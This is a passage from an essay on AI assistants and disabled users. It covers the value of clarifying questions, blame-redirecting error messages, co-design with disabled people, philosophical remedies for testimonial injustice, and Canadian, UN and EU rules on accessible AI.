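Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 70 per cent chance Noreen meant A and a 30 per cent chance she meant B, and that advice is worth 10 points to her if it fits what she meant and nothing otherwise. Replying now gives her 7 points on average and asking first gives her 10, so asking adds 3 points before counting her effort to answer. If typing a full explanation takes effort equivalent to 4 points, an open question leaves her worse off. A question she can answer with one letter, for half a point of effort, still leaves her better off.

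Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask more valuable questions. They removed details from descriptions of photographs, had another model play a user who knew the missing details, and rewarded Qwen3-8B for recovering them. In a preregistered trial, 76 people used the assistant to reproduce pictures with an image generator. The trained version produced closer matches than the untrained one. With the trained version, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534.

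The trained version might not save any time for people who type slowly. Each answer to its questions was about 17 words longer, perhaps because it asked fewer yes-or-no questions. Most AAC users need about a minute or longer to produce 17 words, and at the slowest rate that Frisch and colleagues cite, it takes more than eight minutes. The training reward did not include how much the user had to type, but a developer could subtract that effort from the score.

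Lettered options reduce typing and may suit an autistic user whose mind goes blank at open questions, but they also limit what a person can say. *One Does Not Simply 'Mm-hmm'* reports that AAC users usually value control over their expression more than speed, so an assistant must give someone who picks "something else" enough time to explain.

An assistant's questions can also make people less careful with its answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw one correct recommendation and two that each broke a requirement. For example, the assistant might suggest a lock that a person could install herself, as she wished, but that would take two weeks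 to arrive.

Those who had answered questions felt better understood (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9) but spent less time reading the recommendation (55 seconds, compared with 81). They accepted 52 per cent of the faulty recommendations unchanged, while the others accepted 39 per cent. They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. Noreen might similarly confirm the timing of her dizziness and then overlook another error in the same sentence.

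The researchers planted the same number of mistakes in both conditions, but in real use good questions should prevent some. If the acceptance rates carried over, questions would have to cut the number of faulty answers by more than a quarter (1 − 39/52) for users to accept fewer of them. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that systems run extra checks on whatever they have asked about, because users may check it less.

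### Leaving the fault with the assistant

Some users blame themselves when an assistant fails, and other people may blame them too. One man told Wenzel and Kaufman that when his grandmother's calls through Siri kept reaching the wrong people, his family pressed her to speak to it properly. The family later found that she had been giving the right commands.

Wenzel and Kaufman propose "blame redirection", in which the assistant apologises for an error or explains it as its own fault. Voice assistants had misunderstood all 16 of their participants, most of whom were young adults with Indian or other Asian backgrounds. The participants drew their assistant as a person, wrote it a love letter or a break-up letter, and composed the error messages they would like to hear. One message began, "I might have misheard you", and then offered the closest matches.

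This adds only a few words, and it is honest whenever the assistant is unsure. Users would soon ignore it if it appeared in every reply. Wenzel and Kaufman also recommend occasional compliments, for instance on a user's taste in music, but some participants disliked the idea of personal remarks from a machine. They did not test any of these messages, and they call for a controlled experiment. That experiment should measure both how people feel and whether they check the next answer, because earlier research cited in the paper found that an assistant seems more intelligent when it apologises sincerely.

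### The user's own words and settings

Peet's argument about misreading supports showing people's own words, although he does not propose this. A reader who sees "was before though" beside "has had dizzy spells in the past" can tell that the second is an interpretation. Some people who stutter asked Xu and colleagues for something similar, and many prefer having the option of captions that keep their repetitions.

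Nobody appears to have tested whether this helps disabled users catch mistakes, and the experiment by Zheng and colleagues is not encouraging. The requirements were on screen beside the conversation, yet even participants who had answered no questions identified the planted mistake only 38 per cent of the time. People may check their own stories more carefully than an invented brief. But a full transcript adds more to read, which can be hard for someone with aphasia or dyslexia, so it may be better to quote only the words that decide the matter.

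Seeing the user's own words could help other readers more than it helps the user. Callum's manager would have learned his reason from "stimming is how i listen", even if it appeared below a clumsy email. Callum should choose whether she sees those words, since people write things to an assistant that they wouldn't send to their employer.

Users themselves have suggested control over disclosure, including some of the autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed. Nobody seems to have tested it, but the experiments on disclosure suggest how to design it. Models followed explicit instructions about masking more reliably than they inferred them from a profile, so a saved preference such as "one question at a time" should work better than a diagnosis. Switching a diagnosis off should also remove it from the text the model receives, because the word "autistic" could still affect the answer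 if the software merely told the model to ignore it. However, users would have to find and manage the settings, and those who switch everything off may lose adjustments that helped them.

### Training other people to adapt

NeuroBridge uses language models to teach neurotypical people how a direct and literal speaker might understand them, rather than to change an assistant's replies to disabled users. The learner picks a topic and writes a message, and the program offers three versions, only one of which is clear. In one example, a learner chooses "Is there a way to speed up a vision model on an embedded device?" The program's character asks whether the learner wants to know if it is possible or how to do it. The program then explains the confusion and suggests asking, "What methods can be used?" Other exercises cover figures of speech, ambiguous emojis and replies that may seem blunt.

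Haroon and colleagues based the program on Milton's double empathy problem, which implies that both sides should adapt. They left the word "autism" out of the models' instructions because it might trigger stereotypes, and used examples of literal readings instead.

Twelve neurotypical people at an American university tried the program. Afterwards they strongly agreed that autism is a social difference that others need to understand (6.4 out of 7), but they also tended to agree that autistic people can benefit from social skills training (5.3). One thought that the character's comprehension was "a bit below average". Another felt that the feedback on bluntness "takes agency away from me". The researchers did not measure attitudes beforehand or observe the participants with autistic people, so the study shows that participants found the program useful but not whether it improved their communication.

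A program like this could help Callum if his manager used it, because she might then ask what he meant. But she would have to volunteer, or her employer would have to require it. One literal character also can't represent all autistic people.

### "Cripping AI" and paid co-design

Changing an assistant's replies can't repair developers' earlier choices, such as which recordings to collect. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) want disabled people to help make those choices. "Crip" is a slur that some disabled activists have reclaimed, and "cripping" a technology means exposing its assumptions about normal bodies and minds and rebuilding it around disabled people's experience. Tang, Lin and colleagues ask developers to examine who defines disability, treat what disabled people know from experience as expertise, and recognise the work disabled people do to make technology usable.

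In the paper's case study of stuttering, speech systems are built on the assumption that a capable speaker is fluent and quick. Captions often remove stutters by default, although some people value their stutter as part of who they are. Most collections of stuttered speech come from laboratories, where people may read passages aloud in front of researchers. The nonprofit AImpower.org instead recorded people who stutter talking freely to one another and dictating voice commands, the situations in which they most often use speech technology. Members of the stuttering community or their allies conducted the interviews.

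Tang and colleagues also warn that remedies can create work for disabled users. Developers often ask these users for voice recordings to adapt a system to them. This improves accuracy, but it leaves them to fix a product that works for everyone else without such effort. People who stutter can also find it distressing to listen to their own stutter and label it. Tang and colleagues call for developers to recognise this work and make it rewarding, while the Canadian standard described below explicitly calls for payment.

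Evidence supports some of this. For example, researchers who stutter corrected many labels in an existing collection. But nobody has compared a product built this way with an ordinary one, and the case studies draw on the authors' own research. The authors acknowledge that many disabled people don't want to be called "crip" and that describing disabilities as a group can hide individual experience. The approach also puts changing workplaces ahead of helping autistic workers fit in, which may be right in the long run, but Callum has to send his email today.

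### Refusing or withholding a system

Disabled people may also decide they don't want a system at all. Bennett and Keyes argue in *What Is the Point of Fairness?* that fairness is too narrow a goal because it usually means checking that similar people get similar results. Their example is software that diagnoses autism from children's faces. A developer could make it fairer by adding more girls and children of colour to the data, but that would not settle whether psychiatrists should have so much power over who counts as autistic, or whether an earlier diagnosis helps. They argue for justice instead, which can mean withholding a technology.

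By this reasoning, passing the paired test in the previous section would not be enough to justify using an assistant. If a clinic replaced its receptionists with an assistant that understood Noreen and the patient with the neat sentence equally well, both might still be worse off without a person to talk to. Bennett and Keyes don't discuss such a case, but they want developers to ask this kind of question.

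Withholding a system from everyone would deprive people who benefit from it, and many autistic users praise assistants as patient listeners. Giving each person the right to refuse avoids this problem, provided that refusing is practical. If the alternative to a clinic's assistant is a telephone line with a two-hour queue, someone with dysarthria has little choice.

### Virtuous hearers or changed institutions

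Fricker's remedy is for hearers to develop a virtue she calls testimonial justice. A hearer with this virtue notices that prejudice may have lowered her trust in a speaker and raises it to compensate. If she can't tell how far to raise it, she keeps an open mind or looks for more evidence. Anderson objects that hearers often can't detect their own prejudice, and that many small judgements, each fairly innocent, can add up to a serious injustice. She compares this with economic inequality, which may need changes in the overall system even if each transaction seems fair. Her remedies include integrating groups that live and work apart, so that they inquire together as equals.

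Neither philosopher proposed these remedies for AI assistants, but Anderson's suits a product better. A company can't rely on a model to detect when it is discounting fragmentary messages, but it can hire disabled testers, measure the failures, and give someone the authority to delay a release. A correction to the model then reaches every user, whereas a virtuous doctor helps only her own patients.

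The company should still aim for behaviour close to what Fricker recommends. In the rewritten reply to Noreen, the assistant keeps an open mind and looks for more evidence, as Fricker's virtuous hearer would. Simply making the model trust disabled users more would be a poor imitation, for the reason Peet gives. Fricker's remedy also applies to the people who read what assistants write. A doctor who sees "dizziness since dose increase" in a summary should still listen when Noreen says the dizziness came first.

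Institutional remedies can fail too. A company may set up an advisory panel and ignore its advice, and disabled users outside the company can't easily tell.

### Canada's standard

Canada has written many of these institutional changes into a standard. Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), known as CAN-ASC-6.2:2025, comes from a committee under Jutta Treviranus of OCAD University, which also produced the Trust Meter. The agency requires at least 30 per cent of the experts on its committees to be people with disabilities. These are some of the main requirements:

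| Subject | What an organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Outliers | Report results separately for disabled people, and give risks to them priority over benefits to the majority |
| Participation | Involve disabled people at every stage, and pay them fairly for testing |
| Choice | Offer an equally good and timely alternative, either without AI or with a person who checks the decision |
| Redress | Answer complaints on a stated timetable, allow anonymous challenges and appeals, and keep a public register of harms |
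| Failure | Stop using a system that no longer meets the criteria until someone fixes the problem |

The standard defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average. It distinguishes this from biased data, because many disabled people would still be outliers if the data included them in proportion to their numbers. The standard therefore requires organisations to obtain disabled people's informed consent before subjecting them to AI-assisted decisions, and to offer them an equivalent alternative. Organisations also may not delay action against a threat of serious or irreversible harm because they lack exact figures.

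Such rules fit a clinic or a bank better than a general assistant that Noreen uses at home. It is unclear what an equivalent human alternative to a free chatbot would be, or whether a summary of her symptoms counts as a decision. Separate results for disabled people also require someone to record who is disabled, and according to the standard, such data can easily identify a person. The standard deliberately avoids precise technical tests because disabled people and AI systems vary so much, which makes it flexible but makes compliance harder to judge.

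The standard's "shall" requirements bind only organisations that choose to comply, unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Accessibility Standards Canada can recommend standards to the responsible minister but cannot enforce them. Its *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI* says organisations may use the standard "in whole or in part", so a company could adopt the staff training and leave out the public register. The standard dates from December 2025, and there seems to be no evidence yet of its effect on any product.

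### Treaties, EU law and companies' own rules

Article 21 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states that have ratified the convention to accept AAC, or any other accessible form of communication a person chooses, in official dealings. It requires them only to urge private companies to make their services accessible. A parent whose recorded reply to a government consultation came out garbled would therefore have a better argument under this article than Noreen would against a technology company. Article 21 is not among the 14 articles of the convention that the Canadian standard says it aligns with.

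The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's disability to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to meet EU accessibility rules. The ban would not cover an assistant that merely misreads a fragmentary message, and a general assistant is not automatically high-risk.

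The European Accessibility Act covers listed products and services, including smartphones, consumer banking and online shops. Those that use speech must offer an alternative to vocal input. This helps someone with severe dysarthria whose speech the recogniser can't transcribe, but only if she can type or use a device. The Act mainly concerns whether a person can enter a message. It doesn't appear to set a standard for how well a system must interpret a message that is fragmentary or out of order.

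Companies' published instructions for their models address the problem more directly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec told models to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking, and usually to attempt an answer first. Both passages concern ambiguity in general, not disability.

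The instruction to ask about ambiguity helps only if the model detects the ambiguity. A model may miss it in "Was before though" if it has already interpreted the message as the familiar story about side effects. A company could address this by adding examples from disabled writers to its instructions and tests, and by publishing how often the model asks for clarification when those writers say it should.
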